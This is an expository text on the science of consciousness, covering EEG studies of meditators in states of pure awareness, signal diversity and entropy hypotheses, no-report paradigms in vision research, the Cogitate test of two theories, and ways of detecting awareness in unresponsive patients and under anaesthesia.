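Integrated information theory predicts that a cortex full of silent neurons could support a vivid experience of pure awareness, as long as the neurons are able to fire. In workspace theory and recurrent processing theory, experience depends on what neurons are doing, but in integrated information theory it also depends on what they could do. A silent neuron makes a difference to its neighbours only if it could have fired, just as a quiet smoke alarm is evidence that there is no fire only if the alarm works. Disabling these neurons should therefore end the experience, even though the cortex would be no quieter than before.

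Melanie Boly's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Tononi also works, set out to test the first part of this prediction. Tiny Blue Dot's *Establish That Human Consciousness Can Be Vividly Present*, a funder's account of the project, states the hypothesis that during pure consciousness, most neurons in the relevant part of the cortex should be inactive or firing at low background levels. The team studied long-term Zen and Vajrayana (Tibetan Buddhist) meditators because few people can reach the state reliably. It recorded them with 256 electrodes on closed retreats because a scanner makes deep absorption difficult.

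The study compared pure consciousness with mind wandering during the same meditation, watching a film, imagining the film again, active thinking, resting with eyes open and closed, and open presence, another form of meditation. In the preliminary results, gamma activity was lower during pure consciousness than in any of these other states. The decrease was most consistent at the back of the brain and appeared in both traditions.

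Less daydreaming could explain the difference from rest, but it explains the difference from open presence less well. The state also looks unlike dreamless sleep. In the sleep studies, people reported no experience after stronger slow waves at the back of the brain, whereas in these meditators both delta and gamma activity fell.

The result fits the prediction, but it does not show that the cortex was nearly silent. Gamma power can fall because fewer neurons are firing or because the same number are firing less in step. The decrease was also relative to watching a film, and the cortex can be less active than that while still being far from silent. Only electrodes inside the brain could measure the firing directly, and people who have these for medical reasons are rarely expert meditators.

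Other theories can accommodate lower gamma activity too. A workspace theorist would expect the brain to do less when there is less to perceive and think about. Workspace theory could not easily explain a vivid experience with almost no activity, so the test depends on how far the activity falls and on whether the meditators are right about the vividness. Disabling the silent neurons would distinguish the theories better, because the rival theories give less reason to expect this to change anything, but it would be much harder to do safely.

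### Transcendental Meditation and the choice of comparison

The TM researchers who asked 33 practitioners to trace the intensity of pure awareness also recorded their EEG. They calculated many possible markers and tested which best distinguished meditation from the matched group's silent counting, and which best distinguished it from the meditators' own baseline.

According to *Distilling the neurophenomenological signatures of pure awareness during Transcendental Meditation*, the comparisons with counting and with baseline gave almost opposite results. In the comparison with counting, the best markers were the unpredictability of the signal over time and its *aperiodic* activity, the background left after removing regular rhythms such as alpha. Measures of synchrony between different areas contributed least. In the comparison with baseline, the synchrony of slow rhythms across areas mattered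 most, and unpredictability contributed very little.

Combining the two results, the researchers describe pure awareness as more varied than ordinary thinking, but steadied by slow rhythms that are less prominent at rest. This may be right, but a simpler reading is that the first result has more to do with counting than with pure awareness. Counting is repetitive and might make brain activity more predictable. The counters were also different people from the meditators, so any lasting difference between the groups would affect the comparison between them but not the comparison with baseline. And if unpredictability were a sign of pure awareness, it should have helped to distinguish meditation from the meditators' own rest, unless practised meditators are close to pure awareness whenever they sit quietly.

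The link with slow rhythms may come from the meditation technique itself. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices* describes an earlier comparison of TM with eyes-closed rest, in which alpha rhythms were more synchronized and breathing was slower within the first minute of TM. These changes came so early that they could reflect relaxation or the mantra rather than a silent mind.

The study found little sign that TM affected the rest period after it, but counting did affect the rest that followed. A comparison with rest after counting would therefore have been misleading.

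### Signal diversity

Several of these studies measure how varied a brain signal is, often with *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, which counts the distinct patterns in it. Researchers first turn the signal into a string of binary digits, for example by writing 1 when it is above its average and 0 when it is below. They then read the string from left to right and cut it into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it differs from every sequence that began earlier in the string. A more varied signal produces more pieces.

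| String of 12 digits | Cut into pieces | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 000000000000 | 0 · 00000000000 | 2 |
| 010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 0101010101 | 3 |
| 011001011000 | 0 · 1 · 10 · 010 · 11000 | 5 |

In the second string, everything after the first two digits repeats what came before, so it counts as one piece. New patterns keep appearing in the third string. Recordings contain thousands of digits, which makes the differences between regular and irregular signals much larger.

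A string produced by tossing a coin would score near the maximum, although it has no organisation. The strength of ordinary brain rhythms also affects the score. A strong alpha wave makes the string more repetitive, so diversity can rise just because alpha activity has weakened. Random electrical noise from muscles can raise it too.

Signal diversity is nonetheless a useful guide to overall states of consciousness. It is typically lower in non-REM sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking, and higher than usual under psychedelics. In *Neural correlates of the DMT experience assessed with multivariate EEG*, researchers compared the first five minutes after DMT with the same period after a placebo in 12 people. After DMT, diversity rose across the scalp and alpha activity fell sharply. *Human brain effects of DMT assessed via EEG-fMRI* confirmed both changes and found that diversity rose further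 when people rated the experience as more intense.

Robin Carhart-Harris, who studies psychedelics, proposed the *entropic brain hypothesis* to explain this pattern. The hypothesis is that, within limits, brain activity becomes more unpredictable, or higher in entropy, as experience becomes richer. The limits are necessary because hot gas has very high entropy and nobody thinks it has rich experiences, as Atad, Mediano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Meditation and complexity*.

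### Full minds, empty minds and the same high diversity

If the hypothesis held without exception, signal diversity should be low in pure awareness. In several studies of nearly empty states it is high.

*Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025) recorded ten experienced meditators on a ten-day retreat and compared ordinary mindfulness of breathing with the *jhānas*, a series of states of deep absorption in Buddhist practice. During jhāna, the meditators said that their senses faded. Their breathing slowed, several measures of signal diversity rose, and the brain's automatic response to an unexpected sound became stronger. This stronger response is hard to reconcile with drowsiness, and it shows that the brain can keep registering changes in sound while hearing seems to fade. Chowdhury, Bianciardi and colleagues (2025) likewise found higher Lempel–Ziv complexity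 during concentration meditation in one advanced meditator, and weaker activity in many frequency bands.

Atad and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of meditation in general and found that most reported greater complexity during meditation than during rest or mind wandering. For measures related to entropy, the average difference was 1.2 standard deviations in people who had meditated for more than five years and zero in the others. One study of ten people greatly raises the first average, because its differences were 2.4 and 6.5 while every other difference on these measures was below 1. Atad and colleagues warn against treating their averages as a rigorous meta-analysis.

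One exception is a study of 22 meditators with an average of 22 years' experience, in which Lempel–Ziv complexity was lower during meditation than during mind wandering. Another is a reanalysis, included in the review, of what appear to be Hinterberger's 30 experienced meditators. An entropy measure rose significantly while they attended to the forehead, but the review lists no significant rise in it during thoughtless emptiness. Only the *fractal dimension*, which measures how intricate a wave looks at different scales, increased during emptiness, and the increase was slight.

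The results also depend on what meditation is compared with. Atad and colleagues excluded a study that compared meditation with watching videos, because videos greatly increase signal diversity. In earlier research, watching videos had masked much of LSD's effect on signal diversity. The same meditation could therefore appear to raise diversity compared with rest but lower it compared with watching a video.

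The drug 5-MeO-DMT, a close chemical relative of DMT, seems to offer a quicker route to an empty state. DMT usually produces elaborate visions, but people who take 5-MeO-DMT often describe everything disappearing, including themselves. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative results suggesting that 5-MeO-DMT too raises signal diversity.

Other evidence about the drug is harder to interpret. *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness* reports that alpha activity fell across the head and beta activity at the back. People who lost all sense of a body and of a personal story showed no EEG difference from the other participants. But the researchers averaged the EEG over the whole period and did not ask anyone to report during it, so the average could have obscured a minute of complete emptiness.

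*Vigilance state dissociation induced by 5-MeO-DMT in mice* reports slow waves characteristic of deep sleep in mice that were awake and moving about. If the drug has the same effect on people, some of the "nothing" they report may be a gap in experience, since slow waves often precede sleepers' reports of no experience. Slow waves may equally be a poor sign of unconsciousness under this drug. Mice can't describe their experience, so deciding between these explanations would require people who took the drug to say whether they were aware of the nothingness at the time.

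### Entropy and complexity

Mago and colleagues, who include Carhart-Harris, accept that high entropy can accompany both very rich and nearly empty experiences. Their *complex brain hypothesis* links richness to something else. They assume that the brain keeps a model of the world and revises it as signals arrive from the senses. Its expectation beforehand is the *prior*, and its belief after taking the signals into account is the *posterior*. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is over the possibilities. Complexity, in their sense, measures how far the posterior has moved away from the prior:

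complexity = sum over all possibilities of posterior × log₂(posterior ÷ prior)

Suppose the brain ends up giving each of four possibilities a probability of 0.25. The entropy of this belief is 2 bits, the maximum for four possibilities. If the prior was also 0.25 for each, the belief has not changed, so every ratio in the formula is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the complexity is 0.

Now suppose the prior was 0.97 for the first possibility and 0.01 for each of the others. The posterior is the same as before, with the same entropy of 2 bits, but the complexity is:

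0.25 × log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.97) + 3 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.01) ≈ −0.49 + 3.48 ≈ 3 bits

The example illustrates the formula, not Mago and colleagues' model of psychedelics, in which drugs such as LSD make the brain's high-level priors less certain. A prior of 0.97 would be the wrong starting point for that model. With weak priors and sensory signals that still carry a lot of weight, the brain treats small fluctuations as meaningful and keeps revising its beliefs. Complexity is high, and the person sees patterns everywhere. In jhāna, the priors are also weak, but absorption gives sensory signals little weight. The beliefs stay spread out and hardly move, so entropy is high, complexity is low and experience is simple.

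Mago and colleagues compare this to cream poured into coffee. Entropy keeps rising as the two mix. The swirls halfway through take a long time to describe, but the final mixture can be described as "brown" if individual particles are ignored.

This is so far only a possible explanation of how a brain signal could be unpredictable while experience is simple. Nobody can read the brain's prior and posterior from an EEG, and Lempel–Ziv complexity, despite its name, is closer to entropy than to complexity in this sense. Mago and colleagues suggest testing their idea with the block decomposition method, which may come closer to measuring this kind of complexity. The hypothesis combines low complexity with high entropy for jhāna, but with low entropy for a meditator resting in *nondual awareness*, in which the division between observer and observed disappears. The low entropy matches the reduced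 Lempel–Ziv complexity in one experienced practitioner. Because the hypothesis allows empty states to have either high or low entropy, it is difficult to refute with entropy measurements unless it predicts beforehand which states will have high entropy.

*Pure awareness, entropy, and the foundation of perception* (2026) proposes that pure awareness arises when the brain gives most weight to the lower levels of its model, close to the senses, so that concepts drop away. The rival theory from Mago and colleagues places pure awareness at the higher, more abstract levels. Both theories predict greater entropy, so finding an increase cannot show which is right. Recordings that separate sensory areas from more abstract ones might help decide between them.

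Low complexity also occurs under anaesthesia, when the senses have little influence and there may be no experience at all. Mago and colleagues therefore add another dimension, such as wakefulness, to distinguish empty experience from no experience. They suggest measuring it through the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, which nobody has yet done during jhāna.

### Muscles, drowsiness and expectation

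The muscles of the face, jaw and neck produce electrical activity at gamma frequencies, and it is often stronger than the brain's. A meditator may therefore seem to have less gamma activity when the face relaxes and more when frowning in concentration. Hinterberger and colleagues note that muscle activity shows up mainly near the forehead, temples and back of the head, and much less in the central and parietal areas where they found their gamma decrease during emptiness. This makes the decrease more credible. But they also found more gamma activity near the right temple during emptiness than at rest, which muscle activity could easily explain.

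Gamma findings also conflict, partly because researchers ask different questions. *Increased Gamma Brainwave Amplitude Compared to Control in Three Different Meditation Traditions* and *Simultaneous enhancement of stimulus-induced and stimulus-free gamma in open-eye meditators* both found more gamma activity in experienced meditators than in other people. The first found no clear difference in the meditators' gamma activity between meditation and mind wandering, and the second found some of the extra activity before meditation began. Meditators could therefore have more gamma activity than other people all day and still have less during pure awareness than at other times.

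Comparisons within the same people don't fully agree either. In *Arousal vs. Relaxation*, gamma activity rose at some electrodes on the left during Vipassana, a practice of observing whatever arises, but fell below its resting level during two Vajrayana practices. One of these, Rig-pa, involves resting in awareness itself, so the fall fits the Wisconsin results. The other involves visualising a deity in detail, yet gamma activity did not differ significantly between the two, so the fall can't simply mean that the mind is empty. Hinterberger's meditators likewise showed no significant difference between emptiness and the stream of energy. These studies are small and a larger one might find a difference, but for now low gamma activity is better evidence of deep meditation than of an absence of content.

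Drowsiness is easier to detect, because it raises theta activity and eventually brings recognisable signs of sleep. But a few scattered seconds of drowsiness may still go unnoticed in studies that average over long periods. The theta bursts that accompanied "drifting" in TM suggest that a meditator can move towards sleep and back without stopping the meditation.

Expectation is the least controlled of these influences. An experienced meditator told to empty the mind knows what should happen and has probably spent years learning to want it. That knowledge could change attention, effort and muscle tension before any pure awareness begins. Researchers could test this by teaching two groups of beginners the same technique, telling one group to expect silence and the other vivid images, and comparing their reports and recordings. If the EEG matched what people were told to expect rather than what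 they said they had experienced, it would be a poor marker of the state.

Researchers also make many comparisons in small groups of people. Hinterberger and colleagues tested 728 combinations of brain area, frequency band and pair of tasks, about 36 of which would look significant by chance. They corrected for this, but finding the same pattern again on another day would be more convincing.

*The Neurodynamic Core of Meditation* provides such a check. Thirty long-term practitioners of Rajayoga meditated four times over two days, with rest before and after each session and a mental task between sessions. Theta and alpha activity were higher during meditation than during either rest or the task, and the pattern was very consistent across sessions. Hinterberger's study found the opposite for theta activity, so a result can be highly reliable in one tradition but not hold in another. The Rajayoga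 pattern also remained stable whether the practitioners meditated in silence or followed spoken guidance. Following spoken guidance involves hearing and understanding words, so the pattern cannot be specific to awareness without thought or perception.

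## Separating signs of experience from signs of reporting

A brain pattern that appears in every sitting may come largely from the task of reporting the experience rather than from the experience itself. If an experimenter asks a meditator to click after each silence, some of the meditator's brain activity during the silence may come from watching for it, judging whether it counts and remembering to click. Vision researchers have worked on the same problem for much longer.

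Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing* that people who notice a stimulus and have to report it are also likely to hold it in memory, categorise it and feel surer of their answer. They cannot do this with a stimulus they missed. In the flash experiment, these processes therefore remain part of the difference between "seen" and "not seen" trials, as does the movement if people press a button only when they see something.

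Global workspace theory and most higher-order theories give the front of the brain a key role in experience, but the front of the brain also helps people decide and remember. If people have to report, any theory would predict frontal activity on "seen" trials, so finding it doesn't help us choose between theories. *No-report paradigms* (2015) argued that the demand for reports had biased the search for the neural correlates of consciousness for decades.

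### Reading the eyes instead of asking

The best-known way to avoid reports uses *binocular rivalry*. When each eye receives a different picture, people usually do not see a blend. They see one picture for a few seconds, then the other, although nothing on the screen has changed. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues used this effect in an experiment that *The No-Report Paradigm* describes. It worked roughly as follows:

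1. One eye saw stripes moving left and the other saw stripes moving right, so the person saw leftward motion, then rightward motion, and so on.
2. A camera tracked the eyes. When people see stripes moving, their eyes drift slowly after them and then jump back. This movement, *optokinetic nystagmus*, is involuntary.
3. People pressed buttons to report which direction they saw, and the researchers confirmed that the slow drift matched the reports.
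4. In a brain scanner, people sometimes reported the direction and sometimes only watched. When they only watched, the researchers used the drift to work out when their perception switched.
5. For comparison, people also watched a replay in which the stripes on the screen really did change direction.

When people reported what they saw, switches during rivalry produced more frontal activity than switches during the replay. When they only watched, this difference almost disappeared. Frässle and colleagues concluded that the extra activity came from introspection and reporting, not from perception.

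The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. People see the same leftward and rightward stripes in rivalry and in the replay, so subtracting the brain activity in one from the other removes whatever activity produces those experiences. As Block explains in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It*, the remaining activity relates to the switch rather than to what the person sees. Attention may also have differed, since people with no task can let it drift. According to *Perceptual Rivalry*, paying less attention to the pictures slows the switching.

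### The wave that disappeared

Another supposed sign of experience is the *P3b*, a positive wave in the EEG over the top and back of the head, roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus. Many experiments had found the wave when people saw a stimulus but not when they missed it. In 2020 Michael Cohen, Michael Pitts and colleagues found that it vanished when people saw the stimuli but had no task involving them.

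Their 2024 experiment repeated this with a finer test. A face flashed up for 8 milliseconds, and a mask of scrambled faces followed 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 milliseconds after the face appeared. In one condition, people reported after every trial whether they had seen a face. They said they had on 1%, 4%, 58%, 89% and 95% of trials respectively, with the biggest jump between 33 and 50 milliseconds. A brain signal that depends on the strength of the image should grow steadily with the delay, whereas a signal of experience should jump at the same point as the reports. In the other condition, people ignored the faces and pressed a button only for a green ring, which sometimes appeared in the same place.

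| Signal, and when it occurs | When people reported the faces | When they watched for rings |
|---|---|---|
| P1, 100–140 ms | Grew without a matching jump | The same |
| N170, 140–200 ms | Grew even between the two shortest delays, when people saw almost nothing | The same |
| N2, 250–290 ms | Did not follow seeing | Jumped where seeing jumped |
| P3b, 300–500 ms | Roughly followed seeing | Absent |

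Cohen and colleagues propose the N2 as a sign of experience. But when people reported what they saw, the N2 did not track whether they saw the faces, although seeing a face presumably involved experience then too. The researchers think the larger P3b hid it. They found hints of the N2 in the half of their participants with the smallest P3b, but they looked for this only after seeing the results. They also had to assume that people saw the faces equally often whether or not they reported.

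Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022) tested a similar assumption in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*. People watched striped patches while counting green rings, and were then unexpectedly asked to adjust a patch until it looked like the ones they had seen. On average, they set the contrast to 0.33, when it had been 0.6. After a session in which they reported on the patches, they set it to 0.57. People may see irrelevant things less clearly, but that doesn't seem to be why the P3b disappears. In a second experiment, making the patches fainter while people still reported on them left the P3b much the same. The low setting may also reflect poor memory for something that had not mattered.

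*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* used a video game to show that, on trials with a report, the P3b came 300 to 500 milliseconds after the request to report, long after the stimulus. On trials without a report, there was no sign of it. These results are strong evidence that people can see something without a P3b. Workspace theorists therefore lose a marker they had relied on, but they can still argue that the brain broadcasts information in some other way.

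### Prefrontal activity without a report

The evidence that prefrontal activity reflects reporting rather than experience is weaker than the same evidence for the P3b. The scanner Frässle's team used can miss activity that electrodes inside the brain detect. Block describes experiments in which researchers could tell which picture a monkey was seeing during rivalry from recordings of its prefrontal cortex. The monkeys gave no report and had never been trained to tell the pictures apart, so they were unlikely to be making hidden decisions about them. Panagiotaropoulos, Dwarakanath and Kapoor discuss experiments of this kind, in which reflexive eye movements replace the animal's report, in *Prefrontal Cortex and Consciousness* (2020). Electrodes on the brains of surgical patients have also detected prefrontal differences when the patients did not have to report.

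Michel and Morales, in *Minority reports*, defend prefrontal theories against the charge that prefrontal activity is linked only to reporting. The recordings support them on this point but do not show that the activity is necessary for seeing, because areas throughout the brain are connected and a sensitive enough method might find traces of a picture almost anywhere. In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*, Block adds that recordings inside the prefrontal cortex reveal high-level features of what a person sees but not low-level ones, and only briefly, even when the person keeps looking.

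### The bored monkey

Block's main objection is that removing the report does not remove thought. A monkey that spends hours watching stripes with nothing else to do may well think about them. If it notes whether the stripes seem to be moving up or down, electrodes in the prefrontal cortex could be picking up those thoughts rather than the seeing. Daydreaming would not cause this problem, because it would not change in step with the direction the stripes seem to move.

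His remedy is to change people's experience without giving them a reason to think differently about it. He thinks Jan Brascamp and colleagues achieved this in 2015. Each eye saw a different pattern of moving dots, and every 300 milliseconds all the dots changed direction. When the dots were a different colour in each eye, people easily noticed when one eye's pattern replaced the other's. When the colours matched, a switch between the eyes looked like another change of direction, and people could hardly pick it out. The scanner showed frontal activity at the noticeable switches but none at the unnoticed ones.

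Brascamp and colleagues tested whether rivalry still occurred when the colours matched or whether people simply saw a blend of dots. They showed the eyes different numbers of dots and asked how dense the pattern looked. People tended to describe the density shown to one eye, not a mixture of the two. Block also concedes that the scanner may have been too coarse to detect small prefrontal changes, and that electrodes might still find them.

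Phillips and Morales replied in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms*. The remedy does have a serious difficulty, because the less people think about an experience, the less evidence there is that they had it. Brascamp's team could infer the unnoticed switches only from other trials in which people judged what they saw. A stricter version, which removed all thought about the experience, would also beg the question against theories that say such a thought makes the experience conscious. Block tries to avoid this by removing only *differences* in thought between one picture and the other. That is fairer, but a higher-order theorist who thinks the experience of each picture needs its own thought could still object that a switch without a change in thought would not be a change in experience.

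According to *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, Block bet in 2012 that researchers would settle within a decade whether experience requires access. They have not settled it, and the paper argues that no-report methods do not help solve the puzzle.

### Involuntary signs still depend on reports

Researchers trust eye movements as a sign of what people experience in rivalry because the movements matched what people said they saw. Without those reports, nobody would know that a leftward drift meant the person saw leftward motion, so the method still has the calibration problem.

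Researchers can use a sign in the eyes that has been checked against people's reports to keep the activity of reporting out of a brain recording. People report their experiences in one session and lie silently in the scanner in another. The researchers need only assume that the sign and the experience go together in both sessions. But the method cannot reveal experiences that people are unable to report, because nobody could have checked the sign against them.

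Even the assumption about the two days can fail. *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry* reports that when one eye sees horizontal motion and the other vertical, people see one motion or the other, but their eyes move in a direction between the two. Eye movements usually match perception much better when the two motions are in opposite directions. However, *Neither the number of feature dimensions nor their task relevance* reports no clear trace of the eye movement that the researchers had expected to use to follow people's perception.

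An involuntary sign can also partly reflect reporting. The pupil shrinks and then widens when perception switches. *Separable pupillary signatures of perception and action during perceptual multistability* found that the pupil widened substantially beyond its usual size only when people had to report the switch. An investigator who treated a wide pupil as a sign of experience would still be partly measuring reporting.

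### The Cogitate test

In the Cogitate collaboration's experiments, by contrast, people clearly saw everything they were shown, but much of it was irrelevant to their task. Supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed beforehand with neutral researchers on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

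Of the 256 participants, 120 were scanned with MRI, 102 were recorded with MEG, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains. They saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks they looked out for a particular face and a particular object, so the letters and shapes were irrelevant to the task. In other blocks they looked out for a particular letter and a particular shape, so the faces and objects were irrelevant. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant pictures.

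| What the researchers tested | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the picture | The back held both its category and its orientation, as predicted | The front held its category, but not which face or object it was, and at most a weak trace of its orientation |
| What happens while the picture stays in view | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, as predicted, but information about orientation faded | The front responded when the picture appeared but not, as predicted, when it disappeared |
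| Which areas work in step | The predicted lasting synchrony within the back was missing | The planned measure found no link with the front at the right time; a second measure found a brief one |

The missing response when a picture disappears is the clearest failure for workspace theory. Experience changes when a face gives way to a blank screen, so the workspace should update. Yet none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses in the planned analysis. The front of the brain did respond strongly when an irrelevant picture appeared, although people waiting for a target had no more reason to care about its appearance than its disappearance. This counts against the defense that the response was missing because they hardly cared that the picture went away.

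The missing synchrony is the worst result for integrated information theory, because the theory identifies experience with a connected network. This failure is easier to question, since only 12 of the patients' electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. MEG recordings, which cover the whole head, did not show the synchrony either, but they are less precise. Several other theories also make the prediction about the back of the brain that held up for integrated information theory.

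The results don't refute either theory, because Ferrante and colleagues tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, and supporters can change the location while keeping the central idea. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the results reveal more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. The experiment also had no unseen pictures for comparison, so it could test whether a proposed mechanism accompanies experience but could not identify the activity that produces it. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record single neurons more widely in animals, although boredom will be harder to rule out.

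### When there is nothing to track

These methods do not transfer easily to pure awareness. Eye movements can show when a person switches from seeing leftward-moving stripes to seeing rightward-moving ones, because the two experiences have different objects for the eyes to follow. Pure awareness has no such object, and an experimenter cannot switch it on for a second and a half.

Pure awareness looks like the case Block wants in one respect. If the reports are right, the meditator is not thinking about the experience, so there are no thoughts to confuse with it. But the evidence for this is a thought the meditator had afterwards, and Block's remedy has the same difficulty in the laboratory.

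The version of workspace theory that Cogitate tested predicts that the front of the brain is active when experience changes and quiet while it stays the same. A minute of steady silence with little frontal activity would therefore not count against the theory. The beginning and end of the silence would be more informative, but those are also the moments when a meditator is most likely to notice the change and prepare to report it.

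Investigators can instead delay the report until the sitting is over. The meditator then has no clicker to think about, but the investigator can't time the experience precisely and has to rely on the meditator's memory. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* raises this objection to an experiment by Pitts and colleagues, who asked about irrelevant shapes only after a block of 600 trials. The answers were probably generalisations about events that had happened, on average, more than five minutes earlier. Meditators who know that questions are coming may also rehearse their answers. A surprise question avoids this problem but works only once per person.

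Another is to record meditators throughout, with their consent, without telling them which sittings will include questions or which stretches the researchers will analyse. The periods without questions could then be labelled as in the video-game experiment, where researchers trained a program on trials with reports and used it to label the trials without them. In meditation the labels would be less certain, because programs have so far been poor at recognising even boundary dissolution. The method also risks circularity, because if a program identifies silences by their low gamma activity, the silences it identifies will always show low gamma activity.

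Researchers could instead rely on spontaneous changes in breathing, heart rate or the pupils, which require nothing from the meditator, but these signs are less specific. Breathing also slows in ordinary relaxation and in sleep, so slow breathing alone cannot identify pure awareness. A combination of signs might work better, but researchers would first have to check it against reports.

A simpler experiment would vary only whether people expect to report. The investigator would tell experienced meditators before a random half of the sittings that questions would follow, and before the rest would promise not to ask any, and keep the promise. If the low gamma activity that the Wisconsin team found were equally marked in both conditions, preparing a report could not explain it. The experiment would not identify the silent moments within a sitting, and it could not stop meditators from thinking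 "this is it" without being asked.

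## Looking for experience in people who cannot answer

Meditators can answer questions about a session the next day, but newborns and some patients with severe brain injuries cannot answer questions at all. Researchers have to infer what these people experience, if anything, from tests developed on people who can talk.

The tests ask for very different things, so a positive result means something different in each case.

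| Test | What the person has to do | What a positive result is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Following commands in a scanner or EEG | Understand an instruction and keep carrying it out mentally | Language, memory and attention, and so very probably experience |
| Isolated forearm technique | Squeeze a hand on request during anaesthesia | Understanding of speech at that moment, and probably experience |
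| Response to a briefly shown face or a broken pattern of sounds | Nothing | Processing of the stimulus beyond its first stages |
| Perturbational complexity index (PCI) | Nothing | A brain in the kind of condition in which other people report experience |

### Commands in the scanner

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman five months after a car accident had left her in a vegetative state. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, separately, to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. In healthy people, the first task activates an area that helps plan movements, and the second activates areas that help with finding one's way around. Each task activated the same areas in the woman's brain.

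Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered this activity automatically, but it lasted about 30 seconds, until the researchers told her to rest, which is much longer than the effect of hearing a word normally lasts. Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2010. Five of their 54 patients could change their brain activity on request, and one of these answered questions about his family by imagining tennis for "yes" and the house for "no". The signal to answer was the same neutral word each time, so the word alone could not have produced the right imagery. He got five of six questions right and gave no clear response to the sixth.

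A patient who can do this can report after all, so an investigator could in principle ask him whether anything had been on his mind in the silence between two questions.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults at six centres in Europe and the United States. Of the 241 who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) followed them in brain activity measured by functional MRI, EEG or both. Researchers call this *cognitive motor dissociation*. It occurred even in patients whose behaviour suggested coma or a vegetative state (28 of 140).

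The 25% is not an estimate for unresponsive patients in general, because the centres recruited patients in different ways and used different tasks. Their individual rates ranged from 2% to 45%. Of the patients who had both kinds of test, 46% passed at least one, compared with 18% of those who had only MRI and 13% of those who had only EEG. Having a second chance to pass cannot explain the whole difference. If the three groups had been alike, at most about 31% of the patients who had both tests should have passed at least one, even if no patient passed both. The patients who had both tests were probably more capable to begin with.

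A negative result is much less informative. Of the 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed in the scanner or EEG. Small groups of healthy volunteers passed 70 to 100% of the time. Bodien and colleagues think the tests are harder than a bedside request because patients have to remember the instruction and keep doing the task for minutes. The researchers also set strict thresholds to avoid false positives, which makes real responses easier to miss. A patient may also fail because they were drowsy, don't understand language, or lost concentration halfway through.

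The problem is worse for minimal experience. Someone who feels warm or uneasy but has no thoughts cannot follow an instruction, so the test would always miss them.

Strictly speaking, a positive result is evidence of access, since it shows that the patient can use information. Evers and colleagues point out that the minimal clinical definition of awareness, based on processing and storing information, does not clearly separate awareness from unconscious processing. They propose that a person must also use the information intentionally to reach a goal. Monti's patient clearly did. Anyone who doubts that he had experiences would need a reason that didn't apply equally to people who answer questions aloud.

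Professional guidelines differ on whether hospitals should use these tests. Bodien and colleagues cite American and European guidelines from 2018 and 2020 that support their use, and British guidelines from 2020 that call for more research first. Only a few academic hospitals have the staff and equipment to run them.

### A hand squeeze under anaesthesia

Surgeons often need a patient's muscles limp, so anaesthetists add a drug that paralyses them. If the anaesthetic is too weak, a paralysed patient may be awake and unable to show it. The *isolated forearm technique*, which the anaesthetist Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, leaves the patient one way to respond. As *General Anesthesia* describes it, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the upper arm before injecting the paralysing drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the hand can still move, and the anaesthetist asks the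 patient to squeeze.

The technique tests for *connected* consciousness, which means experience of one's surroundings. A patient who is dreaming has *disconnected* consciousness and would not be expected to respond. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) call the technique the current gold standard for detecting connected consciousness.

*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports that in routine practice, 12 of 260 patients (4.6%) squeezed on request shortly after a breathing tube went into the windpipe. Five of the 12 squeezed a second time to signal pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. Earlier research had suggested a much higher response rate, up to 37% of patients after a painful stimulus.

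Among patients under 40, the rate was 11%, according to *ConsCIOUS2*, the University of Auckland's website for a follow-up study. The follow-up found the same rate in people aged 18 to 40, with 37 of 338 responding. Women responded about twice as often as men, and nobody yet knows why. Patients later remember being aware in only one or two cases in 1,000, according to the website. Interviews after surgery therefore miss nearly all the episodes that the forearm technique detects.

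It is less clear what a squeeze proves. It could be a reflex, like a newborn's grip, but the second squeeze for pain counts against this because the patient has to understand the question to answer it. In the follow-up study, the researchers also spoke a nonsense statement to the patients. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the opposite. The words evidently made some difference, though the numbers are small and at least a few of the squeezes were unrelated to the request.

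Pandit (2025) points out in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* that the overall pattern of movement is also strange. Patients with a free hand rarely use it to attract attention and usually lie still until somebody asks them to move. By contrast, patients who receive no paralysing drug may jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies of 300 such patients, under anaesthesia about as light as in many forearm studies, none moved on request.

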